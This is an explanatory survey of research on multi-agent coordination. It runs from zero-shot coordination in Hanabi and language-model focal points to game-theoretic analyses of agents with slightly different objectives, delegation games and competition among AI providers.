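Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found that ordinary training could outdo the specialised methods in Hanabi with a larger entropy bonus, the reward that many reinforcement learning algorithms add for choosing actions more randomly. They prove that if the bonus is large enough, an idealised form of training that stores a separate probability for each action in each situation reaches the same policy from any starting point, and that this policy treats symmetric actions alike. After training, the designer can remove the leftover randomness by having each agent always take its most probable action.

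Their example has three actions:

| | Partner chooses 1 | Partner chooses 2 | Partner chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent chooses 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Agent chooses 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Agent chooses 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play reaches one of the two outcomes worth 2, but agents from different runs average 0 when paired with each other. A large bonus makes each agent's partner play almost at random. Against such a partner, action 3 is worth 1 and each of the other actions is worth one third. Action 3 therefore becomes the most probable, and after the randomness is removed, every pair scores 1.

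Forkel and colleagues report near-perfect cross-play in Hanabi, above all previous specialised methods, using an ordinary algorithm with an entropy setting of 0.05. The theorem guarantees that policies will be compatible, but not that they will be good. In the lever game, an entropy bonus large enough for the theorem to apply makes each agent's partner nearly random. The odd lever is then the least attractive, so the agents again choose among the other nine. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, the settings that made all runs agree produced extremely poor play.

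Other-play would succeed with the levers, but its designer has to supply the symmetries. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn them from play. Its definition of a symmetry is broader than the strict one, since a relabelling can change the rules of the game as long as it preserves the expected payoff of policies. Other-play led to significantly better coordination with these learned symmetries than with the strict ones. The method is limited to one-to-one relabellings, and its success depends heavily on which policies it learns them from.

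Another approach is to vary the task. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trained agents by self-play across many environments and found that they could cooperate with new partners, including people, in environments they had never seen. The paper presents this as evidence that self-play can be enough for zero-shot coordination, contrary to the common view. This probably works because a habit tied to one layout is of little use in another. Varying the environment would not give agents a reason to prefer one of two conventions that work equally well everywhere, such as keeping left and keeping right.

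Agents can learn shared conventions from human data, but further training may erode them. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) examined Hanabi agents trained with both human data and reinforcement learning. When paired with copies of themselves, all of them scored well above the 19.53 averaged by an agent trained only to imitate humans, but two of them coordinated poorly with that agent.

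Most of this evidence comes from running one program with different random seeds, whereas separate developers would write their own programs. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters for other-play in Yokai. They made 22 versions of the training program, with differences such as network type and learning-rate schedule, and kept the 11 that produced competent agents. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 with each other, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. This supports the usual practice of testing with different seeds, but only for one method in one game. One team chose all the variations, so the experiment could not show how differently separate developers might interpret a description of the method.

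Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, encourage agents during training to direct their visual attention to the same prominent objects, much as people do when working together. This gives the agents something to coordinate on besides the structure of the game, and it improved coordination with unknown partners in their experiments. The method depends on both agents finding the same objects prominent, a kind of shared cue that the original problem excluded by removing the labels.

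## Language-model agents: copies, different models and focal points

Most research on zero-shot coordination assumes that the agents share no labels or culture. Language models, however, are all trained on text that people wrote, so two models from different companies may both have learned that Saturday night is a popular time to go out. This helps them coordinate only if they draw the same conclusion from it.

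### Focal points

Suppose two people who cannot communicate each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they choose the same one. If they chose at random, they would match 1 per cent of the time. In practice, people often choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point. Agents converge on it because it stands out, although the payoffs do not distinguish it from the other options.

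*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses four principles from earlier work to describe how an option can stand out: by being the only one with some property, the only one without it, the central one or the most extreme one. The principles can conflict. In the number game, a player who looks for the centre chooses 50, and one who looks for an extreme chooses 1 or 100.

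To work out a best response, a player needs a belief about what the other will do, and a focal point can supply one. Suppose two players are trying to choose the same number, and each thinks the other is 4 per cent likely to choose 50 and a little under 1 per cent likely to choose each other number. The best response is to choose 50 every time, so they always match. Once each realizes that the other will reason this way, each becomes nearly certain that the other will choose 50. A slight bias in their expectations is therefore enough, provided both have the same one. If one player thinks 50 is slightly more likely and the other thinks 1 is, the same reasoning leads them to choose different numbers every time.

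An agent trained from scratch has no reason to favour 50, but a pretrained language model has learned from many texts in which people treat 50 as a halfway mark and 100 as a round number. It brings these associations to a game it has never played, and so does its partner. Other-play, by contrast, uses only what stands out in the structure of the game, such as the one lever with a different payoff.

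### Copies that must match and copies that must differ

A language model can most easily match a copy of itself with the same instructions. If the model chooses option *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, two copies that choose independently match with probability Σ*p*ᵢ². If it chooses 50 with probability 0.9, for example, the copies match at least 81 per cent of the time.

Being copies of the same model is a handicap when agents need to do different things. Suppose two copies must divide two jobs, fixing a bug and writing the documentation, and nothing in their instructions tells them apart. Each then chooses the bug with the same probability *p*, so they divide the jobs correctly with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. If the designer has set the model to always give its most probable answer, both copies choose the same job every time.

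The limit falls quickly as the number of copies grows. For *n* copies and *n* jobs, the best common strategy is to choose a job at random, and every job gets done with probability *n*!/*n*ⁿ. This probability is 22 per cent for three copies, 9 per cent for four and about 0.04 per cent for ten. The limit applies only while the copies have identical information. If one copy's prompt contains "you are agent 1" and another's contains "you are agent 2", the copies can use different strategies, but they still need to expect the same division of jobs.

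### A theorem about symmetric teams

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, study agents that share both a payoff and a strategy. In their main example, two identical self-driving taxis each choose between a group of passengers going home and a group going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same group. If each taxi chooses the home group with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 1 + 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest, at 1.5, when both toss fair coins. Neither taxi can then improve the expected payoff alone, because either choice yields 1.5 on average when the other taxi tosses a coin.

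Their theorem generalises this to finite common-payoff games in which some agents can swap places without changing the payoff and must use the same strategy. If no small change to the common strategy raises the expected payoff, the profile is a Nash equilibrium, so no single agent can gain by changing its own strategy, even by a large amount.

To see why, suppose that one of *n* agents could gain by switching alone to some action. If every agent instead switches to that action with a small probability ε, the probability that exactly one switches is about *n*ε, while the probability that two or more do is roughly proportional to ε². When ε is small enough, the gain from single switches outweighs any harm from simultaneous ones, so a small change to the common strategy would raise the payoff. This contradicts the starting assumption.

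The agents can be in different positions when they act. If a designer writes one program before knowing which taxi will start where, and every taxi is equally likely to start in each place, the choice of program is still symmetric. The theorem also holds approximately when the payoffs are nearly equal or the common strategy is near a local optimum. But it requires that an agent be able to raise the probability of any single action slightly. Emmons and colleagues note that some learned policies cannot do this, such as those that draw an action from a bell curve.

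For a designer who trains one policy for all copies, the theorem means that retraining a single copy cannot improve on a local optimum, so any improvement requires changing at least two. The theorem does not guarantee that the local optimum is good. In Hi-Lo, two copies that always choose Low are at a local optimum with a payoff of 1. If both instead choose High 10 per cent of the time, the payoff falls to 0.83.

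Nor does it guarantee stability when several agents change in different ways. If one taxi chooses the home group with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, the payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.52. Each taxi then has a reason to lean further in its own direction, until they always split up and earn 2. But if both taxis change to 0.6, the payoff falls to 1.48. Emmons and colleagues prove that in games they call non-degenerate, a local optimum in common strategies survives small, differing changes only if it involves no randomness. (Non-degenerate means roughly that randomising makes a difference to the payoff and that, when nobody randomises, at most one agent is indifferent between actions.)

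They see this partly as a warning, because users of separate copies may modify them, even when pursuing the shared payoff. In their simulations of random symmetric games with two to five players and two to five actions, the best common strategy they found was randomised, and so unstable, in 36 to 60 per cent of games, depending on the game's size. In games that reward everyone for choosing the same action, the best common strategy they found was always stable.

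Copies sometimes do best when they don't try to divide roles. Emmons and colleagues imagine ten robots that earn 1 if all choose action *a*, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the rest choose *c*, and nothing otherwise. If each robot chose *b* with probability one tenth and *c* otherwise, exactly one would choose *b* only 39 per cent of the time. The best common strategy is for all of them to choose *a*, and it is stable.

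### Thirteen models playing copies of themselves

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models coordinate with their own copies in games they play once, without communicating. The researchers ran about 53,000 tests on 13 models. Two were hosted models, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the other 11 were open-weight models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. The researchers told each model that its counterpart was the same model, and asked it for a probability for each action. They rotated the action labels so that a habit of choosing the first option would not count as coordination.

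The two-player games had between two and ten actions per player. Let *a* be the joint payoff the copies achieved, *N* the joint payoff in the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, *O* the best possible joint payoff and *W* the worst. The score is

(*a* − *N*)/(*O* − *N*) if *a* is at least *N*, and (*a* − *N*)/(*N* − *W*) if it is lower.

A score of 1 is therefore the best possible outcome, 0 is the equilibrium baseline and −1 is the worst possible outcome.

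The baseline is easy to beat in games where agents need to match. In Hi-Lo, the worst symmetric equilibrium is the randomised one, which gives each agent a payoff of two thirds. Two copies that both chose Low would therefore score 0.25 and count as having "beaten Nash", even though both choosing Low is itself a Nash equilibrium, and worse for them than both choosing High.

Several of the seven scored games also lack a common payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, a positive score means the copies cooperated even though each could have gained by defecting, so their choices were not mutual best responses. Stag hunt, chicken, battle of the sexes and the public goods game also give players different payoffs for some outcomes. In chicken, each player wants to stand firm while the other gives way. In battle of the sexes, both want to match but prefer different matches. The games closest to a shared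 objective are coordination, where both players gain by choosing the same action, and anti-coordination, where both gain by choosing different ones.

Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved the best joint outcome in five of the seven games. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four games, and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and battle of the sexes. The open-weight models generally beat the baseline in games where matching helped, but often did badly when the copies had to choose different actions. In anti-coordination, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5. In a two-action game with equal prizes, −0.5 would mean that the copies chose different actions a quarter of the time, half as often as if they had tossed coins. Neither model size nor the number of actions reliably predicted a model's score.

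Sinishaw and colleagues attribute these failures to the lack of any signal or player number that the copies could use to break the tie. But they also report querying the two copies as Player 1 and Player 2. Copies that cannot tell themselves apart would score at most 0 on average in anti-coordination with two actions and equal prizes, so GPT-5.6 Luna's score of at least 0.86 is hard to explain without this difference between the copies. The hosted models probably used the player numbers or their positions in the payoff table to choose different actions, while the weaker models made little or no use of them.

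The researchers also formed two teams of two or three interchangeable agents each and had them play six other kinds of game. With two actions, eight of the 11 open-weight models scored below the baseline in three of the six. With three actions, nearly all scores were below it. Gemma 4 e4B, one of the two best models on teams, fell from 0.13 to −0.12 in the coordination game. Every model stayed close to the baseline only in the threshold game, which rewards both teams if enough agents on each team choose a certain action.

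Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that an extra action makes it harder for an agent to predict how its team-mates will split among the actions. A team of three can split between two actions in four ways, and among three actions in ten ways. The researchers did not run the hosted models on the team games because of the cost. The drop therefore shows a weakness in small open-weight models, and it is unknown whether stronger models share it.

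### The Amsterdam and Nottingham questions

Aharon and colleagues compared more than 20 language models with people, using questions from a 2010 study by Bardsley and colleagues. In the 2010 study, about 50 participants answered 14 multiple-choice questions in Amsterdam and another 14 in Nottingham. One question offered Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, all worth the same. Each question was used in three tasks, which asked participants to pick an option, guess what a partner had picked, or try to coordinate with a partner who was trying to do the same.

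The measure of success is the coordination index, which is the probability that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer. If *n* people answer and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, the index is the sum of

*m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

over all the options. Multiplying it by the number of options gives a normalised index, which is about 1 for random answers. With five options, it reaches 5 when everyone agrees. If 30 of 50 people chose Saturday night and five chose each of the other options, the normalised index would be 1.94.

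Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three orders. The table gives average normalised scores for people and for two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. It pools the answers of all models in a family.

| | People | Llama (70B) | Qwen (72B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam, pick** | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| **Amsterdam, guess** | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
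| **Amsterdam, coordinate** | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| **Nottingham, pick** | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| **Nottingham, guess** | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| **Nottingham, coordinate** | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People agreed only slightly more often than chance when they picked for themselves, but much more often when they tried to coordinate. The models agreed almost as often when simply picking as when trying to coordinate. This suggests that most of the models' agreement comes from shared habits, and that they adjust less than people do to a partner who is trying to match them.

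When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, the models still coordinated about as well as people in Amsterdam, but people in Nottingham did clearly better than the models when guessing or coordinating. For example, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two options. When the options were 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many people guessed 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime.

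The researchers varied the reasoning effort of two OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, and found that more reasoning did not clearly improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often produced a long argument and then fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option in a randomly ordered list. When the prompt mentioned Nottingham, it often chose 1978 because the city's football club, Nottingham Forest, won the league that year. Further thought can turn up more reasons to choose an option, but the agents need to settle on the same reason, and an obscure one is less likely to occur to both.

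A cultural prompt, which told the model that it was from Nottingham (or Amsterdam) and that its partner was a person from the same place, had a much larger effect. The pooled models then matched or surpassed people in both cities. In the question about times of the week, the models chose Saturday night almost every time, and the normalised coordination index rose to 4.74. The prompt gave all the models the same point of view, so it partly served as an agreement made in advance.

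### What this implies for different models

A high coordination index for a group of models does not guarantee that any two of them will coordinate. Suppose one model chooses Saturday night 90 per cent of the time and Sunday night otherwise, and a second model does the reverse. Two copies of the same model match 82 per cent of the time, but the two different models match only 18 per cent of the time. Pooling their answers in equal numbers gives a coordination index of about 0.5, because half of all random pairs contain two copies of one model. Aharon and colleagues calculated their index from pooled answers, so it is likely to overstate how often different models would match.

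They also found that models from one family coordinated substantially better than models from several families. This is the same gap between self-play and cross-play seen in Hanabi, but smaller.

A similar problem arises between models and people. In one question, participants chose among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People mostly chose Florida when they tried to coordinate. When the researchers advised the models to choose the option most unlike the rest, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. They coordinated well with each other but would have failed to match most people's choice.

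Aharon and colleagues measured this by mixing people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B. On the Nottingham questions, the normalised coordination index was 0.87 lower for the mixed group than for people alone, and still 0.49 lower with the cultural prompt. In Amsterdam, the prompt reduced the gap from 0.54 to 0.09. Information about a partner's culture can therefore help a model considerably, but the model also has to identify which part of that culture people will use. The main results come from open-weight models that expose their full reasoning, so the findings may not apply to the strongest hosted models.

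### Learning a partner's strategy

Agents that play many rounds can learn about each other from experience. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) builds on a theorem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993. In that theorem, agents begin with a probability for each strategy their partners might use, update these probabilities by Bayes' rule and best respond to the resulting beliefs. If no agent rules out anything that can actually happen, a condition economists call a grain of truth, the agents' forecasts become accurate and they eventually play almost as they would in some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

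Suppose an agent in repeated Hi-Lo assigns probability 0.6 to its partner always choosing Low, 0.3 to its partner always choosing High, and 0.1 to its partner alternating, starting with High. If the partner chooses High in the first round, the probability of "always High" rises to 0.75. A second High makes the agent certain that its partner always chooses High. But if the partner is repeating the pattern High, High, Low, the third round produces a sequence to which the agent had assigned probability zero, so the agent can't use Bayes' theorem to update its beliefs.

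The grain of truth is hard to guarantee because the partner is learning too. Kang points out that a learning agent still follows one fixed strategy, meaning a rule that specifies its action after every possible history. A partner can in principle learn that rule even though the agent's actions keep changing. However, Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that agents cannot in general both keep a grain of truth and best respond after every possible history. Kang adopts Norman's 2022 solution, which requires agents to predict and respond well only along the path that play actually takes. The solution excludes a class of games in which even this is impossible. Two-agent common-payoff games are never in that class, because if one agent plays its part in the best profile, its partner's best response produces the highest payoff.

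Language models do not reliably choose the action with the highest expected payoff, and Kang's own contribution addresses this. In the model, an agent draws one hypothesis about its partner at random, according to its current beliefs, and best responds to that hypothesis. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, the expected loss from doing this is at most the probability that two independent draws would give different hypotheses. For an agent that assigns 90 and 10 per cent to two hypotheses, the loss is at most 0.18, and it shrinks to zero as the agent becomes sure. The proof assumes that the agent considers a finite list of strategies that includes the partner's true one, and that experience eventually rules out the alternatives that would call for a different response.

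Kang tested this with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games, none of which has a common payoff. In the first condition, the model chose its actions directly. In the second, it first predicted its partner's next move. In the third, which followed the theory, the model picked a likely strategy for its partner from a list, and the system then simulated several replies and used the best one. Each run lasted at least 200 rounds.

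By rounds 190 to 200, all three methods were playing some equilibrium in every game, except that the direct method never did in a game about buying goods of uncertain quality. Kang then named one cooperative equilibrium in the prompt and told the agents to expect their partners to follow it. The theory-based method followed it at least 99.5 per cent of the time in every game, while the other two never did. When the agents had to learn the payoffs from noisy observations, the theory-based method followed the named equilibrium 73 to 79 per cent of the time, and the others did at most 15 per cent of the time.

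Because the prompt specified the equilibrium, this experiment shows that the agents could carry out a plan, but not that they could agree on one. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium agents reach either. Suppose two Hi-Lo players each initially think there is an 80 per cent chance that the other always chooses Low and a 20 per cent chance that it always chooses High. Both choose Low, and after one round each is certain that the other always will. Their forecasts are correct from then on, but they stay at the worse equilibrium.

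### Conventions in populations of models

The same issue arises when many agents meet in changing pairs. In 2025, Ashery and colleagues studied small populations of language-model agents playing the naming game, a standard model of how groups come to share a vocabulary. According to *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, two randomly selected agents in each round independently choose a word from a limited list. They receive a reward if the words match and a penalty if they don't. Although the agents only play in pairs, the whole population comes to use one word.

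A population of agents can settle on a word that a single agent would be unlikely to choose, which Ashery and colleagues call collective bias. A simple rule can produce it. Suppose each of ten agents starts with word A with probability 0.6 and otherwise with word B. After a mismatch, the agent that used A switches to B and the agent that used B keeps it, so no agent switches from B to A. The population therefore ends up using B unless all ten agents start with A, which happens only 0.6 per cent of the time.

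A developer who tested one of these agents alone would see a preference for A and predict the wrong convention. The outcome depends on how the agents react to failed matches, which the developer can observe only when they interact.

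## When the objectives differ slightly

Most of the guarantees described so far require the agents to have exactly the same payoff, even if none of them knows what it is. Agents that learn an objective separately usually end up with payoffs that are similar but not identical.

### How one objective becomes several

Suppose a designer trains two systems on a user's ratings. Each system estimates what the user wants and acts as if that estimate were correct. The estimates contain different errors, so the systems have slightly different payoffs. The assistant in an assistance game avoids this by treating the objective as unknown and maximising the objective's expected value, so its payoff is still the user's.

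Suppose matching has a weight *k* of 4, and one of the two controllers on the production line has estimated the right speed at 48 and the other at 52. If both treat the right speed as unknown and consider the estimates equally reliable, both choose 50 once they share their estimates. If each instead treats its own estimate as the goal, it uses its partner's estimate only to predict how the partner will behave, and their mutual best responses are about 49.8 and 50.2.

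The disagreement does little harm here, but the general guarantees no longer apply. With a shared payoff, the best profile is an equilibrium because any switch that helped one agent would help them all. Let *u* be the true payoff, and suppose each agent's estimate of it is wrong by at most δ for any profile. A switch that looks like an improvement to the agent making it can then lower *u* by almost 2δ.

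The best profile is still an equilibrium if every switch away from it by a single agent lowers *u* by more than 2δ. Both agents choosing High in Hi-Lo therefore remains an equilibrium for any errors smaller than 1. But if some switches lower *u* by less than 2δ, one agent may make such a switch and the other may respond with another. Each switch can lower *u* by almost 2δ, so a long enough chain of them can add up to a very large loss.

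Two agents with the same wrong estimate of the objective would still have a common payoff, although the wrong one. But two copies of the same program can have different payoffs, as when the program's objective gives each agent credit for its own part of the work.

### The quality game

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example in which the chain leads to the worst outcome. Two AI agents each provide part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part, so its quality *q* is the lower of the two numbers. People want *q* to be high. Each agent's payoff is *q*, plus a bonus *e* if its own number is the lower one, or *e*/2 if the numbers are equal. Basu introduced the game in 1994 as the Traveler's Dilemma.

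When *e* is 4, the elimination of strategies that are never a best response begins with quality 7. The table shows one agent's payoffs:

| Partner's quality | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent chooses 7** | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent chooses 6** | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent chooses 3** | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent chooses 0** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
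| **Agent mixes 6, 3 and 0** | 9.1 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

A mixed strategy strictly dominates 7, although no single quality does. Choosing 6 is better than choosing 7 if the partner chooses 7 or 6, but gives the same payoff if the partner chooses 5 or less. The other qualities fail because only 6 earns more than 9 against a partner who chooses 7. The last row gives the average payoff from choosing 6 with probability 0.8, 3 with probability 0.1, and 0 with probability 0.1. This average is higher than the payoff from 7 in every column, so the first round removes 7.

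Once neither agent will choose 7, the same argument removes 6, then 5, and so on. Each round needs a mixed strategy except the last, where 0 beats 1 (it gives 4 instead of 3 if the partner chooses 1, and 2 instead of 0 if the partner chooses 0). After seven rounds, only 0 is left. Each agent gets 2, when both could have had 9, and the service has the lowest possible quality. If the agents had shared exactly the same payoff, a unique equilibrium would have been the best outcome.

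Conitzer and Oesterheld write that typical learning algorithms, including no-regret learning, would converge to this equilibrium. But low regret does not guarantee convergence, just as it did not guarantee elimination in the tied game with improved actions. If the two agents move together through all eight qualities, spending equal time on each, they average 5.5. The best fixed choice would have averaged 4.5, so neither agent has any regret.

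The same paper describes a case where the harm happens in a single step. Two charitable funds each have $10,000 to give away. Both value work on global warming at 2 units per dollar, but each values cleaning the streets of its own town at 3. Each fund does better by cleaning its own streets whatever the other does, so each ends up with 30,000 units. If both had given to work on global warming, each would have had 40,000.

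### A small change in the bonus

An agent that undercuts a tie by one step lowers *q* by 1 and raises its bonus by *e*/2, so it gains only if *e* is above 2. For any *e* above 2, the same elimination leaves only 0.

If *e* is below 2, all eight ties are equilibria. An agent loses more than it gains by undercutting its partner, and choosing a higher number forfeits any bonus without improving the service. Every quality is rationalizable, because each is a best response to itself. So lowering the bonus from 2.1 to 1.9 replaces a unique bad outcome with eight possible ones, including the best and the worst.

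Suppose both agents first assume that their partner is equally likely to choose any quality, then best respond to each other's last choice. If *e* is 1.9, both start at 6 and stay there. If *e* is 2.1, both start at 5, undercut each other one step at a time, and end at 0.

Conitzer and Oesterheld call the agents "almost perfectly aligned" because the payoffs in each cell are at most *e* apart and at most *e* away from *q*. This seems generous when qualities run from 0 to 7, since a difference of 4 is more than half the range, but they point out that adding more qualities can bring the alignment as close to perfect as one likes. If qualities run from 0 to 1,000 and *e* is still 4, the payoffs differ by at most 0.4 per cent of the range, and 0 is still the only rationalizable choice.

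The bonus is therefore small compared with the whole range, but it has to be more than twice the size of one step to cause the collapse. If agents can adjust quality in steps of 0.01, a bonus of 0.03 is enough. A designer who checks only that each agent's payoff is close to the true objective would miss this. Allowing fewer levels can help. If the agents can choose only 0 or 7 and *e* is 4, an agent that undercuts a tie at 7 loses 7 and gains 2, so both choosing 7 is an equilibrium again.

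The collapse also takes longer when there are many levels. An agent that considered all 1,001 qualities equally likely would choose 996 or 997, and deducing 0 takes 1,000 rounds of elimination. Agents that reason only a few steps ahead could therefore provide good service at first and worse service as they adapt to each other.

The designer can also give each agent the average of their two payoffs. Whenever one agent gains the bonus, the other loses it, so the average is always *q* + *e*/2 and the agents have a common payoff again. All eight ties become equilibria whatever the size of the bonus, but the agents still have to settle on the best one.

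### Delegation games

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study how failures like this combine with ordinary misalignment. In a delegation game, several people (the principals) each hand their decisions to their own AI agent, which may value the results differently than its principal does.

In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway, with a payoff of 6, and a beachfront road, with a payoff of 2. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each, although they would average 4 if they split up. A passenger may also prefer the scenic route that her car avoids, and a car may plan too poorly to find the best route.

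The paper separates these problems with four measures, each between 0 and 1:

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual** | How similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's | How close an agent comes to a best response |
| **Collective** | How similar the agents' preferences are to each other | How far the agents rise above their worst equilibrium |

Sourbut and colleagues shift and rescale each payoff function to compare preferences, so that any two functions that represent the same preferences become identical. Individual alignment is 1 minus half the distance between the rescaled payoffs of an agent and its principal. It equals 1 when their preferences are the same and 0 when they are opposite. Collective alignment is 1 minus a weighted average of the distances between each agent's payoff and the group's payoff.

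An agent's individual capability is 1 − ε if its choice gets it at least that fraction of the way from its worst possible response to its best. For collective capability, let *w*\* be the highest average payoff the agents could reach, *w*₀ the average in their worst Nash equilibrium, and *w*ε the average in the worst profile that their individual mistakes allow. Their collective capability is δ if they achieve at least

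*w*ε + δ(*w*\* − *w*₀).

For agents that make no individual mistakes, a δ of 0 guarantees only the worst equilibrium and a δ of 1 guarantees the optimum. δ covers anything that helps the agents cooperate, including communication, commitments and norms. In the quality game with *e* at 4, agents with perfect collective capability would both choose 7, which is not a mutual best response.

The main theorem limits how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the best possible. The limit is the sum of a term for individual misalignment, a remainder, and

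*r* × [(*w*₀ − *w*ε) + (1 − δ)(*w*\* − *w*₀)],

where *r* converts the agents' payoffs into the principals'. The first part in the brackets is the loss from individual mistakes and the second is the loss from failing to cooperate. The remainder arises because the agents may give some principals more weight than others. Suppose one option is worth 10 to Alice and nothing to Bob, and another is worth 6 to Bob and nothing to Alice. If Alice's agent has her preferences but measures them on half the scale, the agents' total is 5 for the first option and 6 for the second. They choose the second, although the first has the higher total for the principals.

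A separate bound covers collective alignment. If collective alignment is close to 1, the best achievable average is close to what everyone would get if each agent could have its own favourite outcome. The agents may still fall far short of that average. Sourbut and colleagues prove this with a family of Traveler's Dilemmas. As the number of actions grows, collective alignment approaches 1 while the loss at the only equilibrium approaches the whole range of payoffs, even though each agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and makes no mistakes.

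The measure also helps to judge how closely aligned the agents in the quality game are. With *e* = 4 and the scaling that Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments, collective alignment is about 0.29 for qualities from 0 to 7, roughly the same as for two unrelated payoff functions. For qualities from 0 to 1,000, collective alignment is about 0.99. Between these two cases, the loss rises from 70 to 99.7 per cent of the range of payoffs.

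Individual mistakes can be just as damaging. However small the mistakes allowed, the paper constructs a game whose only equilibrium gives everyone the best possible payoff, but where slightly imperfect agents can end up with almost the lowest payoff. If both agents are at an outcome worth very little, they may stay there because each agent's current response is nearly as good as the best one available to it.

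Sourbut and colleagues varied one measure at a time in randomly generated games with about ten outcomes and held the others at 0.9. The principals' average payoff rose with each measure. The pattern held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, although the bounds became looser. The researchers selected outcomes that fitted the chosen level of collective capability rather than letting agents learn or reason their way to an outcome, so part of the relationship follows from the definition. Random games are also unlikely to contain the long chain of undercutting that makes the Traveler's Dilemma so harmful.

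They also tried to estimate the four measures from observed outcomes and payoffs. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability, because judging capability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved instead. An auditor would also have to observe the agents both separately and together, since individual capability can't be inferred from joint capability, or the reverse.

### When competition makes up for misalignment

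*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much more favourable conclusion. In its model, a user has to choose an action without fully knowing the facts that determine the best choice. Several AI providers have relevant information, and each has its own preferences about what she does. The providers first commit to conversation rules, which specify how their models will respond to anything she might write. She sees these rules, talks to the models and then acts.

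The central assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs is close to the user's. If *U*ᵢ is provider *i*'s payoff and *u* is the user's, there must be weights *w*ᵢ that are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

|Σ*w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ + *c* − *u*| ≤ ε

for every action and every state of the world. Mathematicians call the set of all such weighted averages the convex hull of the providers' payoffs. For example, a doctor might consult several medical models that all favour effective treatments, but each also favours its own sponsor's drugs. No model is well aligned with the doctor, but if every drug company has a model, the biases can cancel out.

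Suppose also that a perfectly aligned model could always lead the user to her best action. Collina and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium among the providers, she then gets at least what she would get with the aligned model, minus 2ε. (Payoffs run from 0 to 1.)

The proof uses a hypothetical switch by one provider to the aligned model's conversation rule. The user would then learn her best action and take it, whichever provider had switched. In equilibrium, no provider gains from this switch, so the weighted average of their payoffs does not rise. That average is within ε of the user's own payoff, apart from the constant, so her equilibrium payoff is at most 2ε below what she would get with the aligned model.

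A second version of the theorem covers a user who reports her beliefs honestly and usually chooses the action that seems best. The guarantee is weaker and requires that her information and the models' information overlap in a certain way. In a third version, she evaluates all the models and then uses only the best one. The 2ε guarantee then holds even if an aligned model could not lead her to the best action. In that case, her payoff is close to what the aligned model could have achieved.

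This works only if the providers respond to one another. In one example, a judge consults a prosecutor's model and a defence lawyer's model, and her payoff is exactly the sum of theirs. If each model tries to influence her as if it were her only source, she averages 5/3, compared with the 2 she would get if she learned the truth.

The assumption about weighted averages could also hold for models whose designers all aimed at the user's objective but made errors. If the errors are independent and average zero, a large enough group of models will satisfy it with equal weights. With ten actions, ten states and ε at 0.1, the paper's bound implies that about 415 models are enough with 95 per cent probability. Fewer may be enough in practice, especially with unequal weights. But models trained on similar data may share errors, and averaging does not remove shared errors.

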